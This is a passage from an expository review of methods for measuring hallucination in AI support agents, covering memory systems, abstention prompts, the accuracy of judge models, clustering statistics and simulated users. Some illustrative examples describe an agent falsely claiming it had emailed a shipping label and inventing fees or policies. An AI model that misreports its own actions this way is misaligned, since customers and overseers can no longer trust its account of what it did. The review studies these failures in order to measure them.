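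In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded the task as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes. Fifteen failed runs involved a change of meaning like this. Such a summary misreports the user's request, so it contains a hallucination even if every film title is real. Removing entries without a source raised the share of tasks agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, but Min and Chen didn't measure how much of this gain in reliability came from fewer inventions.

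In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for invented facts that carried over from a model's earlier replies into later ones. GPT-5.2 wrote replies in 150 real conversations, and a judge model found that 27 of 729 replies (3.7%) repeated or relied on a false fact from an earlier reply. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages of the same length and regenerated those 27 replies, the judge no longer found the problem in any of them.

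This suggests that length alone didn't cause the repeated errors. But the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in its context. The test doesn't show whether the model would invent fewer new facts. Some of the 27 errors might also have disappeared on a second try with the original history, which would have been a useful comparison.

Huang and colleagues also found that one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often led to answers at least as good as those with the full history, though the judge rated overall quality, not invention. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites their work as evidence that a model's earlier replies make a correct answer less likely, which is a claim about accuracy rather than invention.

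*MedBench v5* (2026) measured new and repeated unsupported claims separately. When medical information was missing, late or contradictory, the three models tested made new unsupported claims at about the same rate, but kept and reused earlier ones more often. Cleaning the history may therefore do more to stop unsupported claims from spreading than to prevent new ones.

### Memory across conversations

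Memory software can carry an invented fact into later conversations. It extracts facts about a user, stores them and returns the relevant ones when the user comes back. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such systems on long conversations with 20 fictional users. When GPT-4o answered questions from the stored memories, 15% to 30% of its answers were wrong or fabricated, depending on the system.

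In some of these conversations, the assistant mentions a false detail that the user never confirms. The five systems whose memories the researchers could inspect ignored between 45% and 81% of these details and stored the rest. A shop agent with such a memory might invent a fee and later treat it as a fact about the customer's order.

A longer version of the test added irrelevant dialogue, up to about a million tokens per user. With the memory system Mem0, correct answers fell from 53% to 28%, but wrong or fabricated answers also fell slightly, from 19% to 17%, while omitted answers rose. For each of the six systems, the rate of wrong or fabricated answers changed by less than three percentage points. The irrelevant dialogue mostly led agents to omit answers, which could be mistaken for a rise in invention if only accuracy were measured.

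The memories that deployed assistants store may be more reliable than these stress tests suggest. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a language model compared ChatGPT's stored memories with what users had written and rated 4% as unsupported and 5% as weakly supported. Models can also invent when they have no memory of the user, as in *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional-support conversations in which such models made up experiences for the user.

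### Telling the agent to abstain

A short instruction can directly affect how often models invent answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports a test of instructions to abstain when evidence was lacking. On 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini invented no answers, and GPT-3.5-turbo invented answers to 6%. However, the models also abstained on about 10% of the answerable questions.

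Zero inventions in 50 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The models could also abstain with a single word, which is easier than telling a customer that the handbook doesn't cover her problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports a similar result on a wider set of questions. When prompted to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing if the evidence was insufficient, models abstained more often and were not significantly less likely to answer questions that had answers.

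These instructions, like the retrieval check that Sethi and colleagues required, deal specifically with missing evidence. A rule against revealing private data may be just as strict, but it doesn't cover what an agent should do when it has no warranty terms to quote.

### When the evidence is missing

To follow an instruction to abstain, an agent has to detect that the answer isn't in the context. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved text was insufficient.

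*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which researchers asked 400 questions about each of three document collections after removing the passages that contained the answers. An agent with a search tool that finds text similar in meaning to the query invented answers to 12.8% of the questions and declined to answer 76.7%. An agent that searched for exact words combined with logical conditions invented answers to 8.3% and declined 82.8%. The agents answered the rest correctly without the evidence.

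The researchers' explanation is that a search by meaning can return related passages even when the answer is missing, whereas an exact search that keeps failing suggests the answer isn't there. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the whole search method. A more direct test would keep the method fixed and add irrelevant passages one at a time.

Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, came closer to isolating the effect of grounding. They built a test for PayPal in which language models simulate the customers and the software tools, each given a list of facts and told to stay within it. With complete lists, a judge found invented tool results in 1.33% of conversations and invented customer statements in 0.67%. The researchers then deleted random facts without changing the agent under test. The more facts they deleted, the more often the simulated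 tools and customers invented information.

This is good evidence that missing facts can cause invention, because the researchers changed only the facts and counted inventions instead of wrong answers. The main limitation is that they counted inventions by the simulated tools and customers, not by the agent. A simulated account tool has to return something when the agent asks for a balance, but an agent can tell the customer that it doesn't know. The effect could therefore be much smaller for an agent, especially one instructed to abstain.

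### Changing one part at a time

To learn which part of a context matters, a tester needs to change each one independently and count invented claims. The shop's support agent could have four parts with two settings each:

| Part of the context | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A handbook that covers the customer's question | A handbook without the relevant section |
| Instructions | What to say when the handbook has no answer | No guidance on missing answers |
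| Tool descriptions | Inputs, outputs and errors for each tool | Tool names only |
| History | The full transcript | A record of handbook quotations and tool outputs |

All combinations of these settings give 2⁴ = 16 contexts. Neutral text can keep them all the same length, so that an effect of length isn't mistaken for an effect of the missing section or the shorter history. As in the earlier designs, some questions should be answerable from every context.

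This design needs fewer conversations than separate experiments because each conversation contributes to all four comparisons. For example, half the conversations have the instruction about missing answers and half don't, and the other parts are balanced between the two halves. With the earlier estimate of 430 conversations per group, about 860 conversations, or 54 per context, would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% for any one part, compared with 3,440 for four separate experiments.

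The effect of one part of the context may also depend on another. For example, the instruction to abstain might greatly change how often the agent invents when the handbook lacks the answer, but have no effect when the handbook has it. Detecting an interaction would take about four times as many conversations as detecting a single part's effect of the same size.

The tester should compare every claim with the complete handbook and the log, regardless of what the agent was given, and separately record whether the agent's context supported the claim. A correct guess about a missing rule would then count as unsupported but not false. If claims were checked only against the agent's context, removing a section could appear to make the agent invent more even if it said the same things as before.

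Counting invented policies, order details and actions separately would also test Bousetouane's idea that each part of the context prevents its own kind of failure. If he is right, better tool descriptions should mainly reduce false reports about tools, such as the agent's claim that it had emailed a shipping label, and the handbook should mainly reduce invented fees. The test should include several shops with different handbooks, since a result from one handbook might depend on its wording.

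## Can automatic judges and simulated users be trusted?

Checking hundreds of conversations by hand every time an agent changes is impractical, so most of the tests described so far use a judge model to count invented claims, and many use another model to play the customer. Both can distort the score. A judge may accept an invented fee or reject a true delivery date, and a simulated customer may never ask a question that a real customer would ask and that would lead the agent to invent an answer.

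### How often judges agree with people

Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to extract and check more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The work took about ten hours because the students first had to understand the cited papers. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with the students' consensus.

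| Comparison | Reference verdicts | Content verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HALLUHARD* judge with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On content, the *HALLUHARD* judge agreed with the students most, but less often than the students agreed with each other. The real gap is probably wider than the table's 4.6 points, because each student would agree with the consensus more often than with the other student. Claim extraction was less of a problem. The extractor missed none of the claims that the students found, and only one of its 128 claims was a mistake.

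Ten replies in one domain can show that the judge is not wildly wrong on this kind of text, but they are too few to estimate its error rate precisely. Even if 120 claims were independent, the 95% interval around 87.9% would run from about 82% to 94%, and the lead over SAFE is about seven claims. The 87.9% should also be compared with a baseline. The judge failed more than 70% of the research claims from every model without search, so if the ten replies were typical, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with people on a similar share.

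For law, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. People who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it, and how often two people would disagree can't be measured with a single annotator. Neither check covers medicine or code.

In most disagreements about content, the judge was either more lenient or stricter than the humans. It accepted a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" as support for a general rule about puns, although the annotator said the rule wasn't in the ruling. It also rejected a summary of a psychology book because the model had added sample classroom questions that weren't in the book, while the students accepted the summary.

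Lewis and colleagues ran a larger check for *VISTA*. Three linguistics students sorted 888 claims from 140 conversations into the method's categories. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). GPT-5 matched the students' label on 81.5% of the claims and Mistral 7B on 65.4%. On the simpler task of judging whether a whole turn was verifiable, GPT-5 was right 92.5% of the time, only 9.2 points above the 83.3% that would come from giving every turn the most common label. Llama 3.1 70B scored below that baseline.

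A judge's agreement with people also depends on who the people are and what the researchers asked them to do. The students disagreed with the original labels of the four datasets on 26% of turns, nearly always because they found something unverifiable in a turn that the earlier annotators had accepted. Splitting a turn into claims may make people read more carefully, or the students' instructions may have been stricter.

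A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is given to read. In a separate test on 250 dialogues with a contradiction and 250 without, GPT-5 caught 15% of the contradictions when it checked extracted claims without the full dialogue, and 86% when it had the dialogue as well. A panel whose software drops the oldest turns could miss many cases where an agent contradicts its earlier statements.

### What judge error does to a rate

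Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 12% of invented claims and 12% of sound ones. This example assumes the two error rates are equal, but no one has measured whether that is true of the *HALLUHARD* judge. If 30 of 100 claims are invented, the judge correctly flags about 26 of them and wrongly flags about 8 of the 70 sound ones, so the measured rate is about 35% instead of 30%. If only 10 are invented, it correctly flags about 9 and wrongly flags about 11 sound ones, so the measured rate is about 20% instead of 10%.

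Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Written for hallucinations, with *H* as the true rate, *s* as the share of invented claims that the judge catches and *f* as the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, it is

measured rate = *H* × *s* + (1 − *H*) × *f*

A judge's errors matter more when the agent is better. If the judge is wrong about 12% of claims, whether invented or not, an agent that invents 1% of its claims appears to invent about 13%, and its measured rate can't fall below 12% however much it improves. The errors also shrink the differences between agents, so a real gap of 20 points appears as a gap of about 15.

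Overall agreement isn't enough to tell whether a judge's errors raise or lower the measured hallucination rate. If the true rate is 30% and the judge is wrong on 12% of all claims, the measured rate is 42% when every error is a false alarm and 18% when every error is a miss. Fan and colleagues describe both kinds of error but don't count them, so the direction of the bias in their published rates is unknown.

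A tester who knows *s* and *f* can reverse the formula:

*H* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Estimating a judge's error rates requires human labels, and the correction is only as precise as those labels allow. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones and marks 30% of all answers as correct. Narrowing the interval around the corrected accuracy to less than 10 points takes about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited test questions. At the pace of the students who checked the research claims, labelling 200 answers would take about 17 hours.

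The correction can also make a comparison less accurate when a judge makes different errors on different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had judges mark two models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. That judge did little better than chance on Gemma's answers but considerably better on Qwen's. Using separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Human labels for only one agent's replies are therefore a weak basis for comparing that agent with another.

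### Judges on real conversations

Both human checks of judges described above used research or benchmark dialogues. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead draws on conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes between April and August 2023. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, has 400 English dialogues of two exchanges each. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 dialogues (40.8%). The rate reached 60% for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates.

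These rates come from old models and use a broad definition of hallucination. One reply counts because the model described amphetamine when the user asked how to make it, which is evasive but invents nothing. Another counts because it gets a sum wrong. Replies that conflict with facts make up 157 of the 251, or about 20% of all replies. The selection also left out stories, code and every conversation that did not have exactly two exchanges, so the benchmark is not a random sample of real use, though it is closer to real use than a simulation is. The three annotators agreed moderately on the first 200 dialogues (Fleiss's kappa of 0.591), and one of them labelled the other 200 alone.

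Six open-weight models then tried to detect the hallucinations without searching the web. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Hallucinations caught (of 251) | Sound replies flagged (of 549) | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 43 | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 115 | 87 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 123 | 103 | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 125 | 107 | 29% |
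| Qwen 3 32B | 162 | 94 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 181 | 155 | 42% |

The same 800 replies could thus be given a hallucination rate of 14% or 42%, depending on the judge. Qwen 3, the best detector by F1 score (63.9 out of 100), would report almost the right rate even though it missed 89 hallucinations, because it also raised 94 false alarms. These errors cancel out only when the true rate is close to the one in this sample. If its error rates stayed the same and an agent hallucinated in 5% of replies, Qwen 3 would report about 19%. Stronger judges with search tools should do better, but a plausible overall rate is not evidence that a judge's individual verdicts are right.

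### Does a panel help?

Ren and colleagues also combined the judges by majority vote. Two panels of three models and one panel of five had F1 scores between 58.9 and 62.7, so none beat Qwen 3 on its own. This is probably because the models tended to make the same mistakes, and a vote corrects a judge's error only if most of the panel avoids it.

Judges that share one underlying model are even less independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by one model contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark. Bousetouane's panel normally gives one model three different instructions, which should vary the verdicts more than plain repetition does. However, if the model can't recognize that a court case is invented, neither its strict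 nor its lenient version can.

Some panels have been checked against human judgment. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes adjusting a set of AI judges, which assess chatbot answers about news for accuracy and other qualities, until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. Because the judges were adjusted to reach that figure, it probably overstates how well they would agree on new answers, unless the developers confirmed it on answers they had set aside. The equivalent check for a panel that scores whole transcripts would be to have people mark each turn of perhaps 50 conversations, then compare their marks with each judge's and with the panel's median. This would show whether the panel catches more inventions than its best judge does alone.

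### Why 1,500 claims are not 1,500 pieces of evidence

*HALLUHARD* judges up to 1,500 claims per model in each of its cited domains. Fan and colleagues call this enough for a statistically meaningful estimate, but those claims come from 100 conversations. If an agent misreads a paper in turn 1, five claims may fail together, and a follow-up about the same paper may produce more failures. An obscure opening question can also raise the failure rate for the whole conversation.

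The usual correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to AI tests, divides the number of claims by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of claims per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same conversation. The example below shows the effect with 15 claims per conversation and a measured rate of 30%.

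| Correlation | Equivalent independent claims | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | ±2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 625 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.3 | 288 | ±5.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.0 points |

The correlation between errors in the same dialogue is unknown for *HALLUHARD*, but the counts in AuthenHallu allow a rough estimate. If hallucinations in a dialogue's two replies were independent, about 53% of dialogues would contain at least one. Only 41% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The correlation for a single agent is probably lower, because the dialogues came from several models and a weak model would often hallucinate in both replies.

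Clustering can be far worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. A model that gets one of them right usually gets the others right, so several thousand questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and none of the four closest pairs of top models differ significantly.

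*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat each group of related questions as a cluster. For *HALLUHARD*, each conversation would be a cluster. These standard errors can still mislead when there are few clusters. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that models the clusters was reliable at every sample size. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, because every model gets the same opening questions and a hard question tends to make them all do worse.

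### What repeated runs add

Repeating the same questions can show whether a chatbot answers consistently, which adding new questions does not. For ten weeks in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for its study *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in "a handful of cases" a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

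A single run could have made such a chatbot look better or worse than it usually is. Repeating the test reveals that risk but, as with Roig's repeated probes, doesn't add new questions. Answers may also differ between daily runs because the company has updated the model or the web pages it finds have changed. To isolate chance, a tester would run the same version many times on one day with the same documents. Full Fact's consistency criterion also covers changes that involve no invention, such as an answer going from correct to outdated.

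In a conversation test, the agent, the simulated user and the judge all vary from run to run. Repeating whole conversations measures their combined variation. Rescoring one saved transcript several times isolates the judge's variation, but the judge may give the same wrong verdict each time.

### Real customers and simulated ones

Even with a perfect judge, the measured hallucination rate would be misleading if simulated users asked easier questions than people do. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with people in conversations about choosing gifts, planning trips, planning meals and learning skills. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from language models playing users with 85 profiles.

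The simulated users wrote about 178 tokens per turn, compared with 37 for people, and took fewer turns. They gave purely positive feedback in nearly every conversation, while people did so in a quarter of theirs. They promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for people.

Hallucinations were more common in the conversations with people than in those with simulated users, both per conversation and per turn. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people often asking for specific things, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course, which the assistant could not supply and sometimes made up. If they are right, tests with simulated users understate how often agents invent things.

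The comparison has several weaknesses, though. The participants flagged hallucinations in their own conversations, while third-party annotators labelled the simulated ones. Someone planning a real trip might notice a false detail that an outsider would miss, or might be less careful than a trained annotator. People also talked to models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. Wang and colleagues checked whether this difference affected their comparisons and report that the overall patterns held, but their examples concern feedback and how specific the questions were, not hallucination.

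Reply length is another possible cause. The assistants' replies averaged about 1,300 tokens with people and about 500 with simulated users, and this difference alone could raise the rate per turn.

A cleaner study would give simulated and real users the same tasks and the same assistant, then have one group of annotators label all the transcripts without knowing which kind of user was in each. It should report the hallucination rate per claim as well as per turn. Until someone does this for support agents, a company could compare its simulated conversations with a sample of real ones, checking at least message length, how specific the questions are and how often the user objects.

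### Fixed answers or open conversation

Given these problems, some testers prefer to score replies by rule instead of using judges, as Roig does with RIKER. That way, a small difference in score between two versions of an agent can't come from a change in the judge.

Fan and colleagues object that benchmarks have avoided open-ended replies because they are hard to verify, although people mostly use these models for such replies. Fixed questions also become less useful as models improve. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search already answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty, which leaves almost no room to tell better models apart. But a judge's errors can also hide small differences between agents. If a judge wrongly flags 12% of sound claims, an agent that invents 1% of its claims will be hard to distinguish from one that invents 2%.

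They also argue that tests on supplied documents partly measure whether a model obeys an instruction to keep to those documents. This is a fair objection to using such tests to measure what a model knows. It matters less for a support agent, because a customer given a refund rule that isn't in the handbook is misinformed whatever the reason.

Fixed questions can miss inventions that nobody expected, such as the shop agent's false claim to have emailed a shipping label. That claim came up in open conversation, but a judge had to notice it. Judged conversations are therefore better for discovering what an agent invents, while fixed questions are better for checking whether an update made the agent worse. Once a judged conversation has revealed a type of invention, the tester can often write a fixed question or a log check for it, so the next test doesn't need a judge to find it.

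### What a score report should state

Fiedler proposes a checklist for results that rely on judge models, which includes the judge's error rates and whether the published figure corrects for them. For hallucination in conversation, a report needs somewhat more:

- what counts as a hallucination, whether the rate is per claim, reply or conversation, and how abstentions enter the denominator
- how many different opening questions and conversations there were, with an interval that allows for clustering
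- which model judged, with which instructions, and whether it had the full transcript, the documents and the tool outputs
- how many invented claims the judge missed and how many sound ones it flagged, measured against human labels for each agent compared, and how often the people agreed with one another
- who or what played the user, and how its messages compare with those of real users
- how many times the test ran and how much the results varied

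Suppose the shop's agent holds 300 conversations of three turns, and the judge flags 12% of the 900 replies. People also labelled 200 of the agent's replies from a pilot test. The judge correctly flagged 42 of the 50 that contained an invention (84%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 150 sound ones (6%). Corrected for these errors, the agent's rate of invention is (12 − 6) ÷ (84 − 6), or about 8%. If replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 14%, so a rival agent with a corrected rate of 4% would not be clearly better.
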